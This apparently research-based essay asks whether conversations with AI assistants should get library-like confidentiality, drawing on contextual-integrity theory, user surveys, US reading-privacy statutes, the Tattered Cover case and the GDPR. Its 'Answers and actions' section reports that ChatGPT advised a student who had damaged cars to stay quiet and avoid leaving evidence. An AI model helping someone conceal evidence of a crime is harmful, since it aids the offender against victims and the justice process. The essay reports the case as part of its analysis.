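The number of sensitive questions people ask an assistant can rise even while they hold some back. Suppose people ask 2 million sensitive questions a week, and use of the assistant then grows by half. There should now be 3 million. If people suppress a tenth of these, the provider still receives 2.7 million, which is 35 per cent more than before, although 300,000 are missing every week.

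After a dip in June 2013, total views of English Wikipedia began growing again, while views of the terrorism articles Penney studied, excluding the one on Hamas, kept falling. Researchers therefore have to look at particular subjects, and preferably at the same people over time, since new users may ask different questions.

A more serious objection is that people who use chatbots for support confide in them despite knowing, at least vaguely, that a company holds their words. This is partly because they worry more about a friend, who may gossip or grow tired of them, than about a company that seems remote. Many also have few alternatives. One participant in the American study could not pay $200 for therapy, and others did not want to burden their friends.

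This evidence counts against the claim that stored chats silence users in general. People who confide because they feel unobserved lose little freedom while that feeling lasts, but they build up a record that could hurt them badly if it got out. For them, the case for confidentiality rests more on the risk of exposure than on self-censorship.

### From search engines to chatbots

The studies of 2013 support a limited inference about AI assistants. If people learn from prominent news coverage that the government can monitor their chats, some will probably avoid subjects they think could get them into trouble. A question about dirty bombs is much the same whether someone types it into Google, Wikipedia or ChatGPT.

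The size of the effect on searches is not a reliable estimate of its size in AI chats. A chat usually includes more detail than a search and is often tied to an account, which could make people more cautious, but it also feels like a private conversation, which could make them less cautious.

The inference is weaker still for the woman with the lump, because she is asking about her health and a company holds the record. The nearest evidence comes from March 2012, when Google began combining the data it held on each user across its services. Over the next month or two, searches on sensitive subjects fell by 3 to 7 per cent relative to everyday ones, and health searches fell most. That suggests some people react to what a company does with their data, but the change was small and brief, and it was in searches rather than questions to an AI assistant.

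An experiment could directly measure whether being watched changes what people ask chatbots. Researchers would run their own assistant, offer it free to several thousand adults for two months, and randomly assign them to four groups. One group would read an ordinary notice that the assistant makes mistakes. Another would read that the service stores chats and that staff may look at them. A third would read the same notice as the second, plus a statement that police can obtain stored chats with a warrant. The last group would get a promise closer to a library's, that the service deletes each chat when it ends. Every notice would have to be true, so the service would have to treat the groups' chats differently.

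The main outcome would be the share of people in each group who asked at least one question on a sensitive subject. As Marthews and Tucker did, the researchers would have outsiders rate the subjects beforehand, with separate ratings for trouble with the government and personal embarrassment. Software would label the subject of each question and keep only the label. Participants would have to know about the labeling, which might make all of them more guarded but would affect every group alike.

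The groups would need to be large. If 20 per cent of people normally asked a sensitive question and a notice reduced that to 18 per cent, researchers would need about 6,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. About 900 per group would be enough if the figure fell to 15 per cent.

At the end of the study, participants would report in an anonymous questionnaire whether they had held back a question and, if so, whether they had then taken it to a doctor, a friend or a search engine. A woman who doesn't ask the assistant about a lump may lose nothing if she asks her doctor instead, but if she asks nobody, she may be diagnosed too late.

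## How far a question to an assistant resembles a library record

A question to an AI assistant has something in common with a library loan, a web search, a diary entry and a talk with a therapist. People expect different confidentiality rules for each of these, so anyone who wants to apply the library's rule to assistants has to explain why it fits better than the others.

### Contextual integrity

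The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory for comparisons of this kind. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that a flow of information is proper when it follows the norms of the setting it came from. Privacy in this sense differs from secrecy. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) gives the example of patients who accept that their doctor may consult a specialist about them but would be shocked if the doctor sold the same facts to a marketing company.

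Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes every flow by five elements:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the condition of transfer, which she calls the transmission principle. Examples are consent, a promise of confidence, a sale and a warrant.

Changing any one of them can make an acceptable flow of information unacceptable. For instance, people in a street can see who is watching them, but a video camera removes that condition.

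Nissenbaum starts from a presumption in favour of established norms. She then asks who gains and loses from a new flow of information, how it affects values such as freedom and fairness, and whether it helps the setting serve its purpose. Patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of health care. But the same purpose can justify telling public health officials about an infectious disease against the patient's wishes, so the theory does not always favour the person whose information it is.

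### One question, four recipients

Suppose a woman in an American state that bans abortion tells an assistant that she is seven weeks pregnant. She asks how abortion pills work and whether she can get them by post.

When a woman asks an AI assistant about her pregnancy and her plans, the provider is the first to receive the question. She is both the sender and the subject of the information, and she sends it to get an answer. Under the baseline that Cheon and colleagues use for AI chats, the provider may use a conversation to respond but must justify any other use. They chose this baseline on moral grounds because AI chats do not yet have settled norms.

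An advertiser could benefit from the question without seeing it. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared five services' policies and found that all the providers promise in some form not to sell user data. But in February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its two cheapest tiers. It personalises the advertisements by default, drawing on past chats where memory is on. If a provider used the woman's question in this way, the information would be put to a new use without reaching a new recipient. The five elements do not capture that change well, so AI chats are a good reason to add use as a further element. Nissenbaum reports that a collaborator, Anupam Datta, urged her to add it, and that she is increasingly persuaded.

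Information can also leave a chatbot's website through trackers, pieces of code that report visitors' activity to outside companies. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes how a tracker could link a user's lasting identifier to the context of a conversation. It also cites an earlier measurement in which some chatbot sites shared such context with at least one outside company.

If she asked the question through a work account, her employer might see it. The employer may have warned staff that it monitors those accounts, which would change the condition of transfer. But the information is still about a pregnancy, and employees ordinarily decide when to announce one. Nissenbaum includes prospective employers among those who should be kept from seeing patients' medical information, because they could use it to reject an applicant.

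A great deal depends on how the police get the chat. They might serve a warrant on the provider, search the woman's phone, or receive the chat from a provider that reported it unasked. Waldvogel, in *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, describes a Washington Post review that found a dozen court cases in two years in which public records cited chatbot transcripts. Many of the transcripts came from users' own devices, after a search by police or by the other side in a civil case. A provider's promise of confidentiality would not have kept those transcripts out of court.

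A warrant meets the library's condition for disclosure, but people may still disagree about whether the flow of information is proper. Lisa Femia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote on Techdirt in July 2026 that since the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some officials have targeted websites that only tell people about their options. A supporter of the ban could argue that a warrant for the woman's chat helps enforce a valid law. An opponent could answer that fear of such warrants will stop women from learning how to take the pills safely. Nissenbaum's theory shows that they disagree about which purposes should count, but it cannot settle which of them is right.

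### Five records compared

| Record | What is alike | What differs from a chat | Norm that would carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library loan | It links a person to a subject they wanted to read about | It shows a title without a reason, and the library needs the name only until the book comes back | Remove the name once the service no longer needs it |
| Question to a reference librarian | Someone explains a need to a stranger and gets help | The librarian can help without keeping a transcript, and has a professional code | Use what the person says only to help them |
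| Search log | A company stores typed questions, often under an account | A query is usually a few words long | Keep the log strictly confidential and delete it promptly |
| Diary | It contains private thoughts in the writer's own words | The writer normally keeps the only copy, and nobody answers | Nobody reads it without the writer's permission or a warrant |
| Talk with a therapist or lawyer | People confide fears and plans and receive advice | The professional has a legal duty of confidentiality | Keep confidences, with narrow exceptions for serious danger |

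A question to an assistant most closely resembles a question to a reference librarian, but a librarian's discretion is of limited use if a full transcript remains on a server. A library-like rule for assistants would therefore have to require both a librarian's discretion and the deletion of transcripts, as libraries delete loan records.

Nissenbaum made a similar comparison for search engines in 2011. She looked at what people use them for and concluded that using one is much like searching a library catalogue or doing research, so search histories should be strictly confidential. She suggested that search companies might also delete these histories promptly, as many public libraries do with their records, to reduce the risk of leaks and forced disclosure and the temptation to make money from the histories later.

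Her reasoning fits much of what people do with assistants, but not all of it. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, and 96 per cent said they used it to search for information. But 65 per cent also used it for writing and editing, and 52 per cent asked it for advice. Drafting a letter to an estranged brother with an assistant is closer to keeping a diary or confiding in a friend than to borrowing a library book.

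*AI Chatbot Companies Should Protect Your Conversations From Bulk Surveillance*, which summarizes an argument for requiring police to get a warrant, compares chatbot conversations to a diary. The comparison works well for that purpose, but it gives little guidance on advertising or staff access, because no company keeps a paper diary on its writer's behalf.

Therapists and lawyers offer the strongest model of secrecy, and many users already treat assistants as if the same rules applied. Vecchione and colleagues point out that the statutory duties of licensed clinicians do not cover chatbots, and that the company keeps a fuller record of the conversations than the user has but owes the user very little. Legal privilege for chats would need a new rule. Therapists may also generally break a confidence to prevent serious harm, a kind of exception that libraries never needed. Cheon and colleagues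 draw partly on such exceptions for their criteria on when a provider may report a user to the police. Anyone who wants providers to be as discreet as therapists has to consider whether providers should also warn people in danger, as therapists sometimes must.

### Reasons and plans

A pregnant woman's chat with an assistant about abortion shows why she is asking, which a library loan slip would not show. In *ChatGPT como testigo*, Racovsky (2026) reports that experts think chat histories reveal people's thoughts and intentions more clearly than ever before.

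Even an innocuous request can reveal a lot. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, gives the example of a user who discloses a trade secret by asking for help negotiating a company's loan terms. It adds that each such prompt only starts a conversation, and that assistants increasingly draw on earlier conversations. A provider may therefore hold a connected account of someone's life, whereas a library would have a list of titles.

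Questions to an assistant can reveal why someone is interested in a subject, and advertisers and employers could do more harm with that information than with the title of a library book. This strengthens the case for keeping chats confidential from them. It also means that police access to chats is both more intrusive and more useful than access to library records. A stated plan to poison someone may justify an exception, but it is a poor reason to protect everyone else's chats less. People also use assistants to vent, write fiction and consider things they will never do, so even a chat that seems to state a clear intention may be misleading.

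### Answers and actions

A chat record also contains the assistant's replies. According to Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026), a student in Missouri consulted ChatGPT after damaging 17 vehicles. A police transcript shows the chatbot advised him to stay quiet and avoid leaving evidence. He later pleaded guilty to felony property damage and received probation.

Some of this advice, such as telling a suspect to keep quiet, was ordinary. A library book on criminal law might contain the same advice, and a defence lawyer would give it in confidence. But an assistant, unlike a book, can fit its advice to one person's crime. This gives the public a reason to know what assistants tell people, but no similar reason to know who borrowed which book.

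An assistant's answers, unlike a library's books, come from the provider's own product. This difference weakens the case for keeping answers secret more than the case for keeping users' names secret. Researchers could study dangerous answers without knowing who received them. Users should be free to publish their own chats; otherwise, a provider could use confidentiality to hide its product's mistakes. An assistant can also decline to help, which may prevent harm without anyone reporting the user.

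The comparison with libraries becomes much less useful when assistants act for people. A pregnant woman who asks about pills is seeking information, but if the assistant orders them for her, the chat record also documents a purchase. She may have a strong claim to privacy for the purchase too, but that claim would have to rest on the norms for medical or shopping records, because the library norm protects reading and asking.

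### A business without a professional code

American public libraries get most of their money from taxes, and their staff share a professional code. Most AI providers are businesses that can profit from what users tell them. Christakis found that all five providers in the study trained on consumer chats by default.

Nissenbaum does not think commercial funding determines which norms apply. People pay for private schools and hospitals and still expect teachers and doctors to do more than pursue profit. She notes that Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, once warned that advertising could conflict with good search results. By her reasoning, a company that takes over part of a library's work can be held to some of a library's standards, however it earns its money.

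In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, law professor Mihailis Diamantis doubts that this reasoning would survive in court, because the theory of contextual integrity depends on first choosing a familiar setting for comparison, and the parties will choose different ones. Privacy scholars compare Google's users to researchers in a library, while Google would more likely describe them as consumers of its services or as products for its advertisers. A neutral judge would have no clear way to decide between these descriptions, and over many cases the side with more money and better lawyers would tend to win. Practices that survived a challenge would then become familiar, and the theory presumes that familiar practices are acceptable.

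This is a good argument against telling judges simply to "respect the context". A statute that set a deadline for deleting chats would leave companies much less to argue about. The argument weakens the ethical comparison less, because Nissenbaum also tests established norms against the purposes of the setting. If every provider trained on chats for ten years, users might come to expect it, but one could still examine whether the practice made them less willing to ask honest questions.

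The lack of a professional code also matters for consent. Nissenbaum argues that patients can sensibly sign consent forms they barely understand because they trust the system behind the forms, including doctors' long training, certification and oversight by colleagues. Online, people have only the agreement to rely on. Library readers can trust the librarians' profession in much the same way as patients trust the medical system, but users of assistants have no such profession to trust.

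A provider that seeks profit has more to gain from breaking a confidence than a library has, which strengthens the case for a binding duty of confidentiality. But a provider that gave up personalised advertising and training on chats to meet that duty might have to charge more, and people who could not pay might lose access. Libraries avoid this problem because taxpayers fund them.

### Facts about other people

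A loan record is normally about the borrower alone, but a question to an assistant can also reveal information about someone else. If a user asks about a sister's pregnancy, the provider learns about a woman who may not have an account or have seen the terms, and who cannot delete the chat.

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were built around one user but come to involve other people. The risks include exposing stored information to someone who shares the assistant, drawing sensitive conclusions about people who do not use it, and mistaking another person's speech for the user's instructions. In a family that shares an account, for example, the assistant might mention a daughter's pregnancy while her mother is using it.

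When a user asks an assistant about her sister's illness, the sister's interests strengthen the case for confidentiality. The user's consent cannot justify every disclosure, because she may agree to share her own medical history with an advertiser but cannot agree on her sister's behalf. People ask librarians about relatives' illnesses too, but the library need not keep the details after the conversation.

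Breaking a user's confidence sometimes helps another person discussed in the chat. A man the user threatens, for example, would want to know. Other people's interests therefore support secrecy in most chats and disclosure in a few, and a rule that considers only the user's wishes will sometimes be wrong in both kinds of chat.

### What ChatGPT users find acceptable

Tran and colleagues used contextual integrity to study what users think about the sharing of their ChatGPT conversations. They showed American adults who used ChatGPT at least monthly 30 short scenarios each, in which someone shared the participant's conversations. The scenarios varied at random in seven respects: the recipient, the recipient's location, the recipient's purpose, the type of conversation, whether the user had consented or been told, whether the chats were anonymous, and whether personal details had been removed.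 Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them, which produced 9,000 judgements on each question.

The average rating for appropriateness was 37.6, well below the neutral point of 50, and the average for concern was 67.3. The ratings did not differ detectably by recipient (a hospital, an insurance company, a big technology company or a government agency), by purpose (advertising or fighting terrorism), or by whether the chats concerned health or work.

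Only the safeguards changed the ratings. Failing to tell users about the collection lowered appropriateness by about 4 points, leaving in personal details by 2, and leaving the chats identifiable by 1.4. Even with all the safeguards in place, the estimated appropriateness was only 41 for a hospital that wanted to improve users' experience with AI. Users who had only been informed rated the sharing about as appropriate as users who had been asked for consent, although the researchers emphasise consent in their conclusions. This result supports telling users about the collection more strongly than it supports any particular form of permission.

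These findings fit poorly with Nissenbaum's theory, because her earlier studies with Kirsten Martin had found that people care about all five elements. A small sample is unlikely to be the explanation, since the survey was large enough to detect differences of about three points between recipients. But participants may have disliked all the scenarios so much that the details hardly mattered to them, or they may have skimmed. In a pilot, the researchers required at least five seconds on each scenario but dropped the requirement after participants' approval of the survey fell. No scenario mentioned a warrant or an employer, so the study cannot show whether people would accept a library's exception for court orders.

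Participants were more willing to let chatbots themselves use the record. They gave an average rating of 63 to letting a chatbot use their chat history to personalize its answers, compared with 35 for their search history and 17 for their email. This fits the baseline Cheon and colleagues propose, in which the provider may use a chat to serve the person who wrote it.

About 82 per cent of the American users surveyed called chats sensitive or highly sensitive, which ranked chats above emails and below phone calls and text messages. Their rating was statistically indistinguishable from that of a record of the websites a person has visited. American users thus seem to place chats close to search logs, which Nissenbaum compared with library records.

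Yet the same people tended to disagree that their chats would stay private, with an average of 40. Users' expectations are a poor guide to what providers owe them, because if a duty of confidentiality covered only what people expected to stay private, a company could narrow that duty by teaching its users to expect less.

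## Laws that protect records of reading

In the United States, legal protection for a record of someone's reading depends mostly on who holds it. State laws protect library records, a few states also protect booksellers' records, and a federal law protects records of the videos people watch. Legislators wrote most of these laws before AI assistants existed, so a question about a book can have strong protection in one app and almost none in another.

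### State library statutes

Kentucky and Hawaii are the only states without a statute on library records. Kentucky's attorney general wrote in an opinion that a borrower's privacy right is "overwhelming", but a library that opens its records to the public faces no penalty. Hawaii's Office of Information Practices reached a similar view in 1990, relying partly on the Kentucky opinion. Neither opinion is binding, and the Hawaii office could change its position. These details come from Daignault and colleagues' survey of the law in all fifty states as of December 2025.

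Most of the other 48 states protect the information a person gives to get a library card and any record that links the person to an item. Some protect little else. Nevada's law, for example, covers records that identify a user together with the "books, documents, films, recordings or other property of the library" they used. If a reader asks a librarian about bankruptcy and leaves without a book, the law may not protect a note of the question.

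Arkansas's much broader statute covers information "in any format" that identifies a patron as having requested, used or obtained specific materials. Its list of examples includes computer database searches, reference queries, patent searches and requests for photocopies. New York's statute has a similar list, which a court there applied in 1997. A company believed some employees had used a library system's service to go online at work for personal purposes, and it asked the library system for their identification numbers. The judge refused, partly because granting the request would lead others to make similar ones.

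Library records laws in a few states protect the questions patrons ask. Minnesota's covers the subject a patron wanted information about, Ohio's covers what a person tells a librarian to get a question answered, and Vermont's covers "research questions posed". These definitions suit an AI chat better than one based on loans, because a chat may not mention a book.

The usual exceptions are the patron's written consent, the library's own operations, and a court order, subpoena or warrant. States differ in the details:

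- Pennsylvania accepts only a court order in a criminal proceeding, so a party to a civil lawsuit cannot get the records.
- Illinois lets police identify a suspect, witness or victim without an order when someone is in imminent danger, but not find out what that person read.
- The District of Columbia requires notice to the patron within two working days of a subpoena, and the patron can ask a court to keep the records confidential.
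- Florida lets parents see the records of children under 16, and Vermont those of children under 12. In New Jersey, a parent needs the child's agreement.

Even a broad statute does not create a legal privilege, as a Washington appeals court confirmed in *State v. Hilton* (2011). A judge can still reject a request that reaches too far. In a Florida lawsuit over a road accident, the defendants requested a list of the library books on brain injuries that the plaintiff's family had borrowed. The judge blocked the request in 2010 because it went "too far afield".

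The penalties for breaking these laws are mostly small. Colorado fines library staff up to $300, and a Montana patron can recover $100 or the actual loss, whichever is greater. Arkansas has a stronger deterrent against the police, because its courts may not admit evidence obtained in violation of the statute.

### AI tools and outside companies

Daignault and colleagues think that the phrase "computer database searches" in the Arkansas statute would probably cover an AI program that a library runs to help patrons find books, but probably not ChatGPT, even on a library computer. Their conclusion is sound because the statute applies to information "retained in a library", and the main record of a ChatGPT conversation is on the provider's servers. This limit matters because the words "reference queries" might otherwise suggest that the statute covers ChatGPT.

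Most states do not bind the outside companies that libraries hire. Missouri, however, forbids companies that maintain records for a library from disclosing them. Michigan treats anyone who performs services for a library under a written contract as the library's agent, with the same duty of confidentiality. Montana and New Mexico allow lawsuits against "any person" who breaks the law, which Daignault and colleagues read as including AI companies. But Montana defines a library record as something that a library retained, received or generated, which probably excludes a chat that went directly from the patron to a provider.

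The library may also have a list of who used which computer and when. Such a list could identify the author of an otherwise anonymous chat. Oklahoma's attorney general concluded in 2005 that these lists are confidential, even if someone used the computer for an illegal purpose.

Alabama's attorney general was less protective in a 2014 opinion about child pornography. He allowed library staff to use registration records to report a patron who visited such websites. He did not regard the sites as library materials because patrons could reach them only by getting around the library's filter. Daignault and colleagues warn that a library could apply the same reasoning to an AI chat that broke its internet policy. That would greatly extend an opinion about a serious crime, and it would make a reader's confidentiality depend on rules that few patrons read.

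Another concern is that an AI company could treat a patron's acceptance of its terms as written consent to disclosure. All of these interpretations of the law are predictions, since the survey cites no court ruling on a patron's chat with an AI tool. The survey recommends that legislators mention such tools by name, which would at least save libraries from guessing how the law applies.

### California's Reader Privacy Act

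The library statutes do not cover bookshops, although bookshops hold much the same information as libraries. California addressed this in October 2011, when Governor Jerry Brown signed the Reader Privacy Act. The bill's author, state senator Leland Yee, had called existing protection for book purchases "completely inadequate", according to infoDOCKET's *California Adds Digital Books to Privacy Laws* (2011). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the ACLU sponsored the bill, and Google supported it. The EFF compared the bill's protections to those long given to library records.

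The California Civil Code's *Reader Privacy Act* (2011) defines a book as "paginated or similarly organized content" in print, audio, electronic or any other format, but excludes magazines and newspapers. A book service is a service whose "primary purpose" is to let people rent, buy, borrow, browse or view books. A general store is exempt if books make up no more than 2 per cent of its sales.

Police need a court order to get a user's personal information from a book service. The judge must find that there is probable cause, that the police have a compelling interest in the information, and that they can't get it in a less intrusive way. The provider must have a chance to contest the order before the judge issues it. The police must normally tell the user when they carry it out, though a judge can delay that notice. A party to a civil lawsuit also needs an order and must give the user notice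 beforehand. These rules are close to the procedure Cohen proposed in 1996.

The California Civil Code makes exceptions in emergencies and when the user consents. Police can use an ordinary search warrant if they suspect the holder of the records of sexually exploiting children. The code also requires most providers to publish a yearly report on the demands for records they receive.

A provider that knowingly gives information to the government in breach of the Act may have to pay the user up to $500 per violation. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature (2011), courts must exclude evidence obtained in breach of the Act, and users have two years to sue after discovering a violation. The penalties apply only to disclosure to government, so a bookseller that shared its customers' reading with an advertiser would be subject to other privacy laws instead.

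Delaware passed a similar law on book services in 2015, and a Michigan statute from 1988 covers businesses that sell, rent or lend books, music and videos. California also has an older statute on video rentals, the California Civil Code's *§ 1799.3* (2026). It forbids disclosure to anyone, including advertisers, without the customer's written consent. But a subpoena is enough to override it, without the findings that the Reader Privacy Act requires.

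### The Video Privacy Protection Act

In 1987 a video shop clerk gave a reporter from the Washington City Paper a list of 146 films rented by Robert Bork, whom President Reagan had nominated to the Supreme Court. The paper published an article about the rentals just before his Senate hearings. Kunzelman (2026) recounts in *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look* that members of both parties were outraged. Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act the next year. An early version of the bill also covered library borrowing, but the Senate committee dropped that part because it could not settle how the rules would apply to law enforcement.

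*Wrongful disclosure of video tape rental or sale records*, a section of the U.S. Code, bars companies that rent, sell or deliver "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials" from knowingly disclosing which videos a customer requested or obtained. The customer can consent to disclosure, but only on a form separate from other terms, and advance consent lasts at most two years. Police can get the records with a warrant, a grand jury subpoena or a court order. A party to a civil case must show a compelling need that nothing else can meet, and the customer must have a chance to object.

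A court can award a customer at least $2,500, plus punitive damages and legal fees. If a website disclosed what a million customers had watched and a court awarded each the minimum, the total would be $2.5 billion.

The Act also requires companies to destroy identifying records as soon as practicable, and no later than a year after the records are no longer necessary for their original purpose, unless a request or court order for them is pending. Libraries follow the same principle when they delete a borrower's name after a book is returned. But customers cannot claim damages from a company for keeping records too long. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Sterk v. Redbox* that damages are available only for wrongful disclosure, as Hogan Lovells' *Seventh Circuit Limits Damages Recovery under the VPPA* explains.

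The Supreme Court is considering who counts as a customer under the Video Privacy Protection Act. Michael Salazar subscribed to a newsletter from 247Sports, a sports news site owned by Paramount, and watched videos there. He claims that Paramount told Facebook what he had watched. The Act protects anyone who subscribes to "goods or services from a video tape service provider", and the justices must decide whether this covers all of a provider's services or only its audiovisual ones. According to Baker Botts' *Supreme Court to Take on Definition of Consumer Under VPPA*, the Sixth Circuit ruled against Salazar because he had subscribed to a newsletter rather than an audiovisual service. The D.C. Circuit also reads the phrase narrowly, while two other appeals courts read it broadly.

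At the argument on 14 October 2026, Justice Kagan called the law's wording "relatively clear" and told Paramount's lawyer that companies could either get consent or stop selling people's information. Justice Alito asked why so many lower-court judges had rejected the literal reading. Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* described several justices as hesitant to read the law broadly, while Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, expected a ruling in favor of privacy. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Michael Salazar, Petitioner v. Paramount Global, dba 247Sports* (2025) showed no decision as of 20 November.

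A victory for Salazar would do little for most users of AI assistants. Some might count as customers under the Act if their provider also delivered prerecorded video, but the Act would still protect only information about the videos they requested or obtained, not their questions about cancer or debt.

### Tattered Cover v. City of Thornton

In March 2000, police in Adams County, Colorado, and a federal drug agent were watching a trailer home. The agent searched its rubbish and found an envelope from the Tattered Cover, a Denver bookshop, addressed to a man the court later called Suspect A. The label had an invoice number but no book titles. The next day, officers searched the trailer and found a methamphetamine laboratory in the main bedroom, along with two manuals on making drugs. The books looked new and seemed to fit the envelope.

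The lead officer believed he had enough evidence to arrest Suspect A, but he wanted more. The investigators sent the shop a subpoena for the titles on the invoice and for every other book Suspect A had ordered. The subpoena had no legal force, although recipients usually complied with such subpoenas. The shop's owner, Joyce Meskis, refused.

The officer then sought a search warrant. Several Adams County prosecutors declined to approve one because they were concerned about its scope and subject so, without telling them, he went to Denver's prosecutors. A Denver judge approved a warrant for the invoice and for thirty days of Suspect A's purchases. On 5 April six officers arrived at the shop, and Meskis called her lawyer. A Denver prosecutor persuaded the officers to wait while the shop challenged the warrant.

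In *Tattered Cover, Inc. v. City of Thornton*, the trial judge blocked a police request for a bookshop's records of thirty days of purchases but let the police have an invoice. The shop appealed, and in April 2002 the Colorado Supreme Court ruled that the police could not have the invoice either, though the decision does not bind courts in other states. The court recognised a right to buy books anonymously under both the federal and the state constitutions, but the extra protection against search warrants rests on Colorado's constitution alone. The US Supreme Court had let police search a student newspaper with an ordinary warrant in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), and the Colorado justices conceded that this arguably ruled out stricter protection under federal law.

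Police who want a customer's purchase record from an innocent bookseller must show a compelling need for that specific record, not just a general need to solve the crime. The judge considers whether the police have reasonable alternatives and whether the warrant is too broad, then weighs their need against the harm to people's freedom to read.

The justices required a hearing before the police could seize a bookseller's customer records. Judges normally approve warrants without hearing from the other side, because a suspect who knew about the search could destroy the evidence. An innocent bookseller has no such motive. Readers are also harmed as soon as the police see the record, so excluding the record from a later trial would not undo the harm. The justices noted that the police had started by asking for everything Suspect A had ever ordered and had narrowed their request each time somebody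 resisted.

Readers fear that officials will hold what they read against them, so the harm is greater when police want a record because of what the book is about. The justices gave the example of a baseball book with a Tattered Cover price sticker, found near a drug laboratory. Police might be allowed to learn who bought it to place that person at the scene, because nobody would judge the buyer for reading about baseball. In this case, the police wanted to show that Suspect A had bought drug manuals, as evidence that Suspect A had run the laboratory.

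The city gave three reasons for needing the invoice, and none persuaded the court. It wanted to prove that whoever ran the laboratory did so deliberately, but a working laboratory already proved that. It also wanted to show that Suspect A slept in the bedroom, but the record did not show that police had compared his fingerprints with those on the glassware, checked the sizes of the clothes, or asked the neighbours. Several people's belongings were in the room, so an invoice for two books would not have shown who slept there. Finally, the city wanted to use the books to connect him to the crime. The court replied that he might have bought them for a friend or out of curiosity, though it accepted that the city's explanation might be more likely.

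Meskis gave evidence of a chilling effect, as did another bookseller and an official of the American Library Association, and the city did not rebut it. Meskis had received more than a hundred letters of support, which are good evidence that her customers cared but weaker evidence that they would have stopped buying controversial books.

The justices found only one earlier bookshop case, a 1998 dispute involving Kramerbooks in Washington. The independent counsel investigating President Clinton had subpoenaed two bookshops for records of Monica Lewinsky's purchases. A federal judge required him to show a compelling need for the information and a sufficient connection between it and his investigation, and to explain in writing how he met that test.

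Amazon later fought two similar demands. In 2006 a federal grand jury in Wisconsin sought the names of people who had bought used books from a seller under investigation for fraud and tax evasion. The prosecutors needed witnesses and were not interested in what the customers had read. The judge still would not let them contact buyers who did not consent, and proposed that Amazon write to customers and ask for volunteers. In 2010 a federal judge in Seattle ruled that North Carolina's tax officials could not make Amazon link customers' names to the particular books and films they had bought. She based her ruling on the First Amendment and the Video Privacy Protection Act.

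### One question in three services

Suppose a man who cannot pay his debts is reading a book about bankruptcy and asks whether he would lose his house. Police investigating hidden assets might want to see his question, and a lender might pay to advertise to him.

| Law | Chatbot on a library computer | Assistant inside an e-book reader | General assistant asked to summarise the book |
|---|---|---|---|
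| State library statutes | Cover the library's own records; rarely cover an outside company's | May cover a library loan, but not a purchase | Do not apply |
| Reader Privacy Act (California) | Does not cover a general chatbot | Probably applies | Does not apply |
| Video Privacy Protection Act | Does not cover the question | Does not cover the question | Does not cover the question |
| *Tattered Cover* (Colorado) | Unsettled | Strong argument if a bookseller holds the record | Unsettled |

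If a patron opens ChatGPT in the browser of a library computer, the library has no contract with OpenAI and little control over the company's copy of the chat. If a Michigan library instead licensed an assistant under a written contract, the supplier would be the library's agent and could not freely disclose the record. A duty of confidentiality would therefore cover the patron's chat only in the second case.

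Suppose instead that he has bought the e-book and asks an assistant built into the reading app his question. In California, an app that mainly sells or displays books is a book service. The Act protects information about a person's use of a book, which should include a question he asks about a passage. Investigators would need a court order that meets the Act's standard. But the app may send his question to a separate AI company that does not sell books, and it is unclear whether the Act would bind that company. If he had borrowed the e-book from a library, Arizona's statute would help him, because it specifically mentions e-books.

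A reader who asks a general assistant to summarise a book and then asks it about his house loses California's protection, which covers only services whose primary purpose is providing books. The exclusion made sense in 2011, when it exempted supermarkets that sold a few paperbacks. It now also exempts services that may learn far more about a reader than a bookshop does.

In Colorado, a man whose chat was sought by police could argue that the reasoning in *Tattered Cover* should extend to it. Police nearly always want a chat for its contents, the purpose that most troubled the court. But the justices could also think of several innocent reasons for buying a drug manual. If the man had written that he had moved money into his brother's account to hide it from creditors, a judge would find fewer innocent explanations and a stronger need for the record.

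### The European Union's rules

In the European Union, the man would have much the same protection in all three services. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers libraries, booksellers and AI companies. It also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU.

Article 5 requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified and explicit purposes, and not to use it later in a way that is incompatible with them. The organisation may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as those purposes require. If a provider collected the man's question in order to answer it and later wanted to use it to sell loans, it would need his consent or would have to consider how closely the purposes were related, the setting in which he asked, how sensitive the data was, and how the new use could affect him. These factors resemble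 the questions that Nissenbaum asks about a new flow of information.

The GDPR's storage rule is similar to the duty to destroy old records in the Video Privacy Protection Act, but it has no fixed one-year limit. European regulators can enforce the GDPR rule with fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the American act, video customers cannot claim damages when a company keeps their old records.

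The European rules leave companies some room because each company chooses and announces its own purposes for using data. A company that lists improving its models as a purpose from the start can argue that it needs to keep chats for longer. It may also rely on its "legitimate interests" instead of consent, unless the user's interests outweigh them. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, such as a question about a lump in the breast, and to data about religion and political opinions. It has no such category for reading or debt, so a question about bankruptcy would not get this extra protection.

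The GDPR leaves police access mostly to other EU rules and to each country's criminal procedure. It has no equivalent of the hearing that Colorado requires before police can see a bookseller's records. American reading laws protect readers most strongly from the police and often only weakly from the company that holds the records. The GDPR puts stronger limits on what that company does with the data.

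### Amending the American laws

State legislators could close part of the gap by copying Missouri and Michigan. A library statute could cover any question a patron puts to an AI tool supplied by the library, no matter who stores the record, and apply directly to the tool's supplier. The statute should also say that accepting a company's terms is not consent to disclosure. This would protect patrons who use the library's own assistant, but not those who open a public chatbot in the browser.

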